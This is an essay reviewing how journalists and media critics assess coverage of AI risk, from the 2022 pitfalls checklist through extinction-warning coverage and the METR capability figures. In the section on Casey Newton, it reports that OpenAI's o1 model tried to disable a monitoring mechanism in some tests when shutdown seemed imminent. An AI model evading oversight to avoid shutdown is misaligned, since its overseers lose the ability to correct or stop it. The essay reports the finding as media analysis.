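# How journalists and media critics judge the coverage of AI risk

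## Background, and the eighteen pitfalls listed in 2022

Coverage of AI risk is journalism about the damage that artificial intelligence does or could do. It covers two different subjects, present harms and existential risk. Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as discriminatory hiring, surveillance, medical errors and the exploitation of workers who produce training data. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Reporters can investigate present harms in the usual way, by obtaining the software and talking to the people it hurt. Existential risk has no victims to interview, so reporters have to weigh forecasts, laboratory tests and the views of experts who disagree.

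A small literature assessing coverage of AI risk has developed since 2022. Working reporters and editors wrote some of it, and more appeared in trade reviews such as the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) and Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers the news business. The rest comes from outside researchers, either computer scientists who advise journalists or communication scholars who do content analysis, which means coding many articles by fixed rules to count their sources, topics or tone.

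Four terms recur. *Hype* means claims about a technology's power that go beyond the evidence, including both promises of a cure and prophecies of doom. Most writers use it to mean exaggerated promises. Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that overestimating what AI can do raises the risk of exposing the public to harmful technology and of narrowing research. *Anthropomorphism* is describing a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. *False balance* is giving two views equal standing when the evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one, though critics of AI coverage disagree about which view that is. *Agenda-setting* is the power of news media to decide which problems the public and politicians attend to.

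### The checklist

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), two computer scientists at Princeton University, published *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* on September 30, two months before ChatGPT came out. Much of the later criticism starts from this list. In the blog post that introduced it, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, they explain that they drew it up after reading over 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat and noticing that many misled readers in similar ways. They sorted the pitfalls into four groups. The right-hand column below gives the outlet whose article they chose as the example.

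| Group | Pitfall | Example from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed human-AI comparison | 1. Attributing agency to AI | New York Times (Bakpax) |
| | 2. Suggestive imagery, such as robots above a story about software | CNN |
| | 3. Comparison with human intelligence | CNN (diagnosis) |
| | 4. Comparison with human skills | CNN (diagnosis) |
| Hyperbolic, incorrect or non-falsifiable claims | 5. Hyperbole | New York Times (Bakpax) |
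| | 6. Uncritical comparison with historical transformations | Financial Times |
| | 7. Unjustified claims about future progress | New York Times |
| | 8. False claims about progress | New York Times (Bakpax) |
| | 9. Incorrect claims about what a study reports | New York Times (Bakpax) |
| | 10. Deep-sounding terms for banal actions | New York Times |
| Uncritically platforming those with self-interest | 11. Treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral | Financial Times |
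| | 12. Repeating PR terms and statements | New York Times (Bakpax) |
| Limitations not addressed | 13. No discussion of limitations | New York Times (Bakpax) |
| | 14. Limitations de-emphasized | CNN (diagnosis) |
| | 15. Limitations in a "skeptics" framing | New York Times Magazine |
| | 16. Downplaying human labor | New York Times (Bakpax) |
| | 17. Performance numbers without caveats | Bloomberg |
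| | 18. The fallacy of inscrutability | WIRED |

Most of the argument rests on five of the eighteen pitfalls. One is attributing agency to AI, which means describing a system as acting without human supervision or implying that it soon may. The example is a sentence in The New York Times about artificial intelligence starting to "take over" grading in classrooms. The sentence leaves out the teachers and engineers who set up the software and are responsible for its grades.

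Comparing AI with human skills is a subtler fault, because the comparison may rest on a real test. CNN reported that AI might diagnose disease as successfully as health professionals. Kapoor and Narayanan object that diagnosis has many steps and the software performs only a small part of them. They add that such comparisons hide how few settings AI tools work in at all, a claim that is less convincing now than it was in 2022.

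The example of treating company staff as neutral parties is a November 2021 Financial Times article about Sciolink, a product for supervising exams remotely. The reporter quoted almost only the people who made it, while students, non-profits and senators were objecting to such exam surveillance.

Articles that do include critics can still label them "skeptics", which presents them as people who fail to see the technology's potential. A New York Times Magazine article on language models introduced one objection with the words "Some skeptics argue". Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the label let the writer avoid the substance of what Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and others had argued.

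Bloomberg reported that a crime-forecasting algorithm from the University of Chicago "touts 90% accuracy", but gave no details to help readers interpret the figure. The omission matters because accuracy depends on how common the event is. If a city block sees a crime in one week out of twenty, a program that always predicts "no crime" is right 95% of the time but useless, because it never predicts a crime.

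The last pitfall is the most open to dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan call it a category error to describe AI tools as inscrutable black boxes, because this draws scrutiny away from the developers' choices. A lender must obey anti-discrimination law however its model works, and outsiders can test the results. One reader reasonably asked beneath the blog post whether "black box" might still be useful for general-purpose language models. A reporter can hold a company responsible for a system while accurately reporting that its engineers cannot trace how the system reached an answer.

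### Two articles taken apart

The main worked example is "The Machines Are Learning, and So Are the Students", a December 2019 New York Times feature about Bakpax, a product that marked schoolwork. Kapoor and Narayanan annotated the roughly 1,500-word piece and counted 19 issues.

Some of the pitfalls are plain errors. One reporter wrote that an auto-grader "teaches itself how to score", but it only compared pupils' answers with correct answers that people had entered. The reporter also cited research for the claim that machine-learning systems can lift students above the level that human tutors achieve, but the term "machine learning" does not appear in the linked study.

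Nearly all the article's material came from company spokespeople, and Kapoor and Narayanan found some of its phrases, such as "read students' handwriting", on the company's archived website. The article mentions a possible privacy problem in passing, then quickly follows it with a reassuring quote from the developer. The remaining issues are mostly omissions. The article leaves out the teachers who devised and digitised the assignments, and the long record of educational technology that promised a revolution and failed.

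Bakpax shut down in May 2022, which the blog post treats as unsurprising. Companies with working products also fail, so the closure is weaker evidence against the article than the misread study is.

The CNN article, from September 2019, has nine issues. Its headline, "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease", matches a conclusion of the review it covered. But the review also found that fewer than 1% of papers on these diagnostic tools followed robust reporting practices. An expert told CNN that the real story was the "shoddy" general standard of evaluation, but CNN put the quote at the end of the article. The picture at the top showed a robot arm shaking a human hand, although the article was about finding patterns in medical images.

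### How far the method reaches

Kapoor and Narayanan found recurring faults by closely reading 50-odd articles, but that method is poorly suited to measuring how common the faults are. They give no rates and do not describe the sample as random, so readers can't tell from the list whether company staff dominate one AI story in ten or nine in ten. Ten of the eighteen examples come from just two articles, seven from the Bakpax feature and three from CNN's story on diagnosis. None comes from TechCrunch or VentureBeat, though both were in the sample, while Bloomberg and WIRED, which were not among the five outlets, supply one each. These limits don't undermine the individual annotations, which anyone can check against the articles.

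The list warns against exaggerating a product's merits or understating its makers' responsibility, but no item covers a story that underrates what a system can do. It concerns hype about software for schools, hospitals, investors and police. Human extinction comes up only in a closing remark in the blog post, where Kapoor and Narayanan write that widespread stories of AI wiping out humanity overshadow current problems such as bias and tools that do not work, and that the news media must therefore play their agenda-setting role responsibly. They gave no measurement of that effect. Within a year, the extinction warnings of 2023 and essays about them, such as Will Douglas Heaven's in MIT Technology Review, had made their concern the main dispute.

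### The same complaint from 2023 to 2026

Beckett, Finn and colleagues (2023) reprinted the checklist in *Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, a UNESCO handbook for journalism teachers. Kapoor returned to the subject in *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, a May 2023 CJR article written with Hilke Schellmann, an investigative reporter who teaches at New York University, and Ari Sen, a data journalist at the Dallas Morning News. It sets out what reporters should ask before they write, whereas the checklist is for finding faults in finished articles.

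The first questions are about training data: how much there was, what kind, whether it resembles the people the company will use the tool on, whether the people in it consented, and who labelled it and for what pay. Amazon's researchers scrapped a résumé filter in 2017 because it had learned to discriminate against women. They had trained it on the résumés of past hires, who were mostly men.

The reporter should next ask how the system was tested. A company may quote "95 percent accuracy" from a test on held-back portions of its original data, which reveals little about how the system performs elsewhere. The reporter should also ask which kind of mistake is worse. In cancer screening, a false positive may mean an unnecessary test and a false negative a missed tumour. This distinction was central to ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will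 reoffend. Accuracy was similar for Black and white defendants, but Black defendants received twice as many false positives.

The last topic is the harm that AI is already doing to people. Epic, a large health-technology company, released a tool for predicting sepsis in 2016, and hundreds of US hospitals used it without independent validation. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers tested it and found that it worked much worse than advertised. After further reporting by Stat News, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports and Wired obtained a model for detecting welfare fraud and found that it discriminated against women and non-Dutch speakers and did little better than random guessing.

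These cases are a better argument for scepticism than the 2022 annotations, because in the last three someone outside the company examined how the tool performed. But they all involve predictive tools built for a single task. Bender told CJR that companies had begun to sell "everything machines", and that "you can't test that claim."

In May 2024, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* supplied some of the counts that the checklist lacked. Nielsen wrote this review of academic research for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, which he directed, and Nieman Lab ran the same text as *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). Its central numbers come from a 2018 study of British coverage that J. Scott Brennen led at the institute. Nearly 60% of articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry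 supplied 33% of the unique sources, almost twice as many as universities did. Canadian researchers found that reporters covered AI more as business than as science, and that "very few critical voices" appeared in established media. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies and found mostly "positive evaluations and economic framing".

Nielsen concludes from the older evidence that industry leads the coverage of AI and that reporters often take its claims at face value. This goes against a common complaint among technologists that the press is obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen grants that such stories exist and cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calls the tendency "AI panic" and says that it draws attention away from present harms. He also notes early research on British headlines about generative AI, which found that they alternated between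 great promise and imminent danger.

The numbers support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. An article about a product launch can be hostile, and a count of sources does not show whether the reporter checked their claims. Most of the studies also predate the boom in generative AI, as Nielsen acknowledges, and research has been slow to catch up. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, 2026) analyses 208 articles from three leading US newspapers, all from the year before that boom. Such figures also tend to lose their context when they are repeated. The summary page of the UNESCO handbook by Beckett and colleagues states that industry products dominate 60% of "tech news" and that business people are the largest group of sources, at 30%, but gives no country or year.

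By July 2026, critics were complaining less about initial coverage of AI products than about the lack of follow-up. Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, said in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that outlets rarely go back to ask whether a product worked, whether people adopted it and what it cost them, because reporters have moved on to the next release before anyone could answer. She blames speed and money more than credulity. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute said reporters still tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny, and that they focus on big releases while underestimating AI's current and future effects. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic said journalists crowd around whatever fills their social media feeds. He wants them to cover what is possible now rather than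 hypotheticals.

These are three people's impressions, not backed by any count, though Simon's agrees with the checklist and Porto's fits Bakpax reasonably well. Warzel's advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because existential risk is hypothetical by definition and a newsroom that took him literally would barely cover it. The field also changes so fast that coverage of what is happening now soon goes out of date.

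### Which pitfalls still hold

The advice on sources remains the most relevant. A company has the same interest in its own product whether the product is weak or strong, and reporters have more reason to want an outside test when it is strong.

Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about unjustified predictions also stands, although the prediction they used as an example came true within two years, with ChatGPT. It was a New York Times sentence from February 2021 forecasting that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the article lacked evidence for the forecast, and that is still true even though the forecast was correct. But a reader who thought they were calling the forecast wrong would have been misled.

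The claim that AI tools work only in a narrow range of settings was true of most products on sale in 2022, but as a general statement it is now out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks and grades each task's difficulty by how long skilled people need to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's suite also answers part of Bender's objection, because it tests general-purpose systems, though mostly on software.

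AI models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Kapoor, asked for comment, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

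AI's performance on everyday work is uneven too. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how its coding agents perform for its own researchers. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported from these figures that agents finished 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of a finished model. So the modest version of the fourth pitfall still holds. A score on one kind of task is poor evidence about a whole job, which was the problem with CNN's story on diagnosis.

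Agents also complicate the first pitfall. Writing that a system acted without supervision was usually a mistake in 2022, but it can now be accurate. The question of who is responsible for the act remains, and it came up again in 2026 in the dispute over models "going rogue". Gebru and Bender say in *「超知能」近づく？* that this phrase shifts responsibility from the company to its product.

The rule about bare performance numbers applies to press reports of METR's own results. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, which many readers won't learn elsewhere. But he doesn't mention that the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so a reader could easily suppose that the models do a week's work reliably. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s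 time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual testers differ, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is therefore the safer figure for a reporter with room for only one METR number.

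## 2023: how critics judged the coverage of extinction warnings

In a 22-word warning published on May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader of Meta had signed.

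Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told him that the center kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about the details could all sign, and that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message". The single sentence gives no mechanism, date or probability, so reporters had little to check and the news was mainly who had signed it.

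The center's headline began "Top AI Scientists Warn". Roose's headline in The New York Times credited "Industry Leaders" instead, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) and ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* also named the industry rather than scientists. These headlines turned a warning from scientists and executives into one from the industry alone, though three are too few to generalise from. Roose also introduced the opposing view with "Some skeptics argue", the phrase that Kapoor and Narayanan had criticised, and quoted no sceptic by name. To his credit, he told readers that researchers sometimes don't explain how AI would cause such a disaster.

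*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply posted the next day on the site of the research group fast.ai, accepted that the risk might be growing but denied that it should be a global priority. It pointed to people who use AI recklessly or maliciously, arguing that a "rogue human" with AI could do anything a rogue AI might one day do, and much sooner.

### How prominent the story should be

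A week after the statement, Mike Laws interviewed John Mecklin for Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). Mecklin edits the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which was founded in 1945 by Manhattan Project veterans and publishes the Doomsday Clock. He said the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the downsides of AI seriously and start managing the technology. He was judging the warnings by their effect, which leaves open whether they are accurate. He added that scientists and policy experts disagree about whether AGI will ever exist and how long it might take.

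In 2022, Mecklin had told Covering Climate Now, a climate-journalism initiative, that the Bulletin covers "the most important things first and most strongly". He argued that if the press neglects existential dangers, there will be no civilization left in which other issues can matter. An editor can apply this rule to AI only after deciding that AI is such a danger, and Mecklin did not say that it was. Laws and his co-author Jon Allsop came closer to saying so in their introduction. They suggested that because experts are debating whether AI is an existential threat, journalists may have to get used to covering it as one. This inference is weak, because a dispute among experts is a good reason to report the dispute but doesn't determine how much space it should get.

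### Why the idea spread

Will Douglas Heaven, who covers AI for MIT Technology Review, wrote an essay that June about how an extreme view had become a mainstream one. Low (2023), in *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*, reposted nearly all of it. Heaven takes the basic argument from a 2017 paper by Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who signed the statement. It has three premises:

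1. People could build a machine that outsmarts every other intelligence.
2. They might not be able to control it.
3. It might do things they do not want.

People could build a machine that does things they don't want, even killing everyone, and be unable to stop it.

The premises and conclusion of this argument are all about what is possible, so a reader can accept the whole argument and still not know how much to worry. If each of the three premises had an even chance of coming true, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight. At one in ten each, it would be one in a thousand. Extinction would be less likely still, because most of the things people don't want a machine to do are far less harmful than killing everyone.

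Heaven objects that such futures depend on "a string of what-ifs" and so sound like science fiction. Vold had conceded much of this, writing that arguments about unprecedented events must be theoretical and that estimates of how or when they might happen are subjective. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, went further and told Heaven that there was no more evidence of existential risk than there had been in 1950. That claim is harder to make now than in 2023, because the AI agent incidents of 2026 bear on the second and third premises, though they are not evidence of extinction. Some of the scenarios also depend on fewer what-ifs than Vold's. Hendrycks told Heaven that a broken system could be disastrous without being all-powerful.

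Heaven then asks why so many people had come to take the idea at face value. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, told him that existential risk "has always been a good story", and Whittaker compared belief in it to religious fervour. Chollet also said people saw ChatGPT as a sudden jump in what AI could do and expected more jumps to follow. Whittaker thought that conversing with a chatbot made it seem human-like, which led people to credit it with other powers.

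The remaining reasons concern the companies. Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society, suspected that coming regulation had pushed people to take a position. A company that talks about a distant danger can agree with regulators that AI is risky without giving up anything it sells today. Chollet added that leading AI firms depend on the public believing that AGI is coming and that they will build it. He said that frightening people is a good way to convince them that your work is powerful.

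Heaven quotes more sceptics than signatories, but one of the sceptics, Andrew Ng, had partly changed his mind. Ng, who cofounded Google's AI lab, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he told Heaven that he was keeping an open mind and talking to people to learn more. He expected "massive problems" from AI but still struggled to see how it could lead to extinction.

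Heaven writes about how a belief spread. He does not audit news articles, so his essay is poor evidence about how well reporters covered the warnings. His reasons also do not settle whether the belief is true, because a good story that suits a company can still be correct. Heaven had helped spread the warnings himself. In May 2023 he interviewed Hinton about Hinton's departure from Google, and other outlets picked up the interview. Fortune (2023) quoted Hinton telling MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* also drew on Heaven's reporting.

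### Why newsrooms took it up

In Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published in May 2023, Felix Simon, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, described the coverage as a hype cycle. A new technology arrives with great promises, and then some people predict an apocalypse for an industry or for democracy while others predict a utopia. After a few months, reporters turn to the technology's real effects and the hype fades. Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, blamed the breathless coverage on lost advertising, smaller newsrooms and the need for search traffic.

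The article's figures show that the volume of coverage picked up in January and February 2023 and within six months was close to Bitcoin's level in 2021. They don't show that coverage split into extremes, a claim that rests on Simon's judgement and a handful of alarming headlines. Later events fit Simon's cycle only partly. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had moved on from extinction and was using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Six months later the warnings were back in the news, a return that Simon's cycle doesn't include.

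Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose complaint of "AI panic" Nielsen cites, asked reporters about the coverage for Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told her that negative scenarios get more clicks and that congratulating a company holds no one accountable. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica pointed out that everyone has grown up with films about AI taking over. Karen Hao, then at the Wall Street Journal, said that the long-term worries grow out of real short-term ones. Weiss-Blatt's best figure on readers' appetite comes from The Guardian, where an article on worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios, though this compares only two articles.

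Her main complaint is about money. She writes that most coverage of the warnings leaves out effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, and the overlapping rationalist community. It also rarely mentions their biggest funders, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose money built up hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

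Weiss-Blatt gives no count to support "rarely", and there are counterexamples. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a news feature on AI lobbying, traces Moskovitz's money through his foundation, Open Philanthropy, to think tanks and congressional staff. In 2023 the Washington Post ran a sceptical feature on how elite universities became "fixated on the AI apocalypse". Only a content analysis could show whether such articles are exceptions. By December 2025, newsrooms' own funding was also being questioned. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* described the Tarbell fellowships, which place early-career reporters at news organisations. The fellows have full editorial independence and work under the outlets' own editors, but supporters of faster AI development say the outlets are accepting free labour from one side.

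The three questions are good and apply equally to people who forecast a golden age. Weiss-Blatt directs them almost entirely at people who warn about AI, arguing that optimists build things while "doomsayers" try to stop them. But that difference has no bearing on who funds a forecast. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) accuses a documentary of false balance for putting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she describes as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. If scientific standing is the test, though, Hinton and Bengio pass it as easily as Li does, and both signed the 2023 statement.

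### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The most common objection to the coverage was that it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The editors of Nature made this argument in a June 2023 editorial, and Hanna and Bender later made it in Scientific American, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply published in 2024, quotes the Nature editorial as calling extinction narratives "fearmongering" and "not constructive".

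*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) revived the objection in The Intercept after several chief executives called for a slowdown. Lennard doesn't claim to know whether the executives are sincere. She argues that, whatever they believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, and she finds it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But that opposition also counts against her argument, because it grew after more than three years of extinction warnings, so the warnings had not stopped people from caring about present harms.

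In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether concern about one kind of AI risk displaces concern about another. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 people in the United States, then 3,000 split evenly between the United States and Britain, then 4,800 in the United States. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ.

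Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was, and how large its impact would be. In the table, a positive number means the existential headlines raised the rating.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
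| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after adjustment.

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and mostly didn't make them less worried about anything else. The exception, and the only possible sign that the headlines distracted people from other risks, is the fall of 0.42 in the second study. It narrowly missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

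This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline crowds out a reader's other worries. However, the study tested only one brief exposure, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Participants also rated each harm in the table separately, so they could give every harm a high score, while an editor with one front page or a legislature with a few weeks for AI bills has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

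There is some evidence, though looser, on whether extinction warnings distract legislators. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into two claims. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects take attention from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of this. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. The clearest case in favour of the distraction argument is Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which emphasised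 existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers.

Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so Weiss-Blatt's question about funding applies here too. The examples are public and easy to check, but they show only that politicians did not ignore present harms. No one can observe how many more bills on discrimination or surveillance there would have been without the extinction warnings. Editors' choices are easier to study, because a researcher could count stories about present harms before and after May 2023 and compare outlets that gave the statement different amounts of space. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were not designed to do this.

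### Whether fear is a sales pitch

Chollet's remark about fear and power repeated a familiar argument. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* (spring 2023), Weiss-Blatt collected Sam Altman's gloomier statements and quoted Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times, who argued that a company selling "fearsome power" needn't worry about scaring off customers. She compared this with the alarm over Facebook's power to manipulate voters, which also advertised Facebook to anyone who wanted to buy persuasion. Richard Seymour made the argument again in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), writing that when insiders say their product might end humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

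The marketing explanation plausibly accounts for why some executives talk this way, but it leaves out most of the interesting signatories of the 2023 statement. A professor who studies pandemics, for example, has no AI product to sell. Hinton had just resigned from Google, and Bengio is an academic. Meta, which did have AI to promote, did not take part, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called the fears "preposterously ridiculous". Readers who saw only that "industry leaders" or "executives" had issued a warning would have had little reason to doubt the marketing explanation.

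In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) also cites evidence from outside the statement. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although refusing might have cost him $2 million in equity.

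Alexander concludes from this that the stories about corporate motives are "clearly false", but his evidence doesn't establish that. Amodei could have been sincere in 2013 and still find the warnings commercially useful now. Neither a commercial motive nor Amodei's sincerity would settle whether the warnings are true. A reporter who discounts everything the executives say still has to deal with the researchers who have nothing to sell. It also isn't obvious that the warnings attract investors. Lennard, a critic of the companies, mentions that AI stocks fell during the warnings of September 2026.

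## Late 2024 and 2025: whether the press takes AI too seriously or not seriously enough

By the end of 2024, some critics were making the opposite complaint, that the press was too quick to dismiss AI. In *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for Nieman Lab that December, Shakeel Hashim wrote that most journalists responded to talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with "an eyeroll and a scoff". AGI usually means an AI that matches or exceeds people at any cognitive task. Hashim wrote that many reporters thought it was a marketing stunt, but that people inside the AI companies were sincerely trying to build it and many expected to succeed within two years.

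He compared this with the press's slow start on climate change. In 1988 James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told the US Senate that man-made warming was real, imminent and potentially catastrophic. Hashim said journalists then spent decades on "both-sidesism" (false balance), so the public and politicians took the problem less seriously. To avoid repeating the mistake, he wanted newsrooms to stop framing AGI as a stunt, to cover AI much more, and to examine what AGI would mean for policing, war and inequality.

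Hashim had an interest in the request for more coverage. A note under his article disclosed that he was grants director at the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that funds AI reporting. He also edited Transformer, a publication about AI. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* describes it as a Tarbell project funded mainly by the foundation Coefficient Giving.

### How far the climate comparison holds

Quoting doubters about climate change was more defensible in 1988 than Hashim implies, and it became false balance as the evidence accumulated. By 1988 climate scientists had a century of thermometer readings and thirty years of direct measurements showing that carbon dioxide was building up in the air, and they had known since the nineteenth century how the gas traps heat. But they did not yet have a firm consensus that people were already warming the planet. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate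 Change said in 1990 that unequivocal detection of the effect was probably a decade or more away, and it did not conclude until 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence.

In December 2024, the evidence on AI risk was expert opinion, with no equivalent of the thermometer readings. *We’re already living in the post-A.I. future* (Wallace-Wells, 2025) cites a survey by the researcher Katja Grace in which a third to a half of top AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or an equally bad outcome. The survey shows that the worry was not fringe, but the estimates are guesses, and the researchers disagreed. METR first published its time horizons three months after Hashim's article, and they measure what models can do, not how dangerous the models are.

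Hashim had a stronger case on timing, where experts were closer to agreement. He wrote that even Yann LeCun expected AGI within a decade or two. But LeCun had called the fears of extinction ridiculous, so the charge of false balance doesn't fit a reporter who quoted him opposite Geoffrey Hinton on the danger. Experts really were split on that question. Hashim also conceded that the people predicting AGI "could be wrong". His comparison works better as an argument about how much attention reporters should give AI risk, because Hansen's warning deserved their time well before scientists had settled the question.

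### The columnists who expected AGI

Casey Newton made a similar complaint the same month in his technology newsletter, Platformer. *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* divides critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous", and Newton sides with the second camp. To show that AI was real, he cited good evidence of a large industry, though not of AGI: ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice.

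Newton's evidence of danger was weaker. In OpenAI's tests, its o1 model tried to disable a monitoring mechanism 5% of the time when testers made it appear that the model would be shut down. Newton called this "probably no reason to panic". He also quoted Amazon's security chief, who said attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. Those figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

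Newton's main target was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and probably the best-known AI sceptic. Marcus had published questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 later answered them all correctly. Marcus replied that companies often train new models on the exact examples he publishes, and that the models still get slight variations wrong. He added that "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't", meaning that rapid early progress may not continue.

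Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, called the article one of Newton's most poorly considered. Others objected to the division into two camps. Willison (2024) links to a reply by Benjamin Riley, who counted at least nine kinds of sceptic. Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real but the hype is manufactured, a position that fits neither camp.

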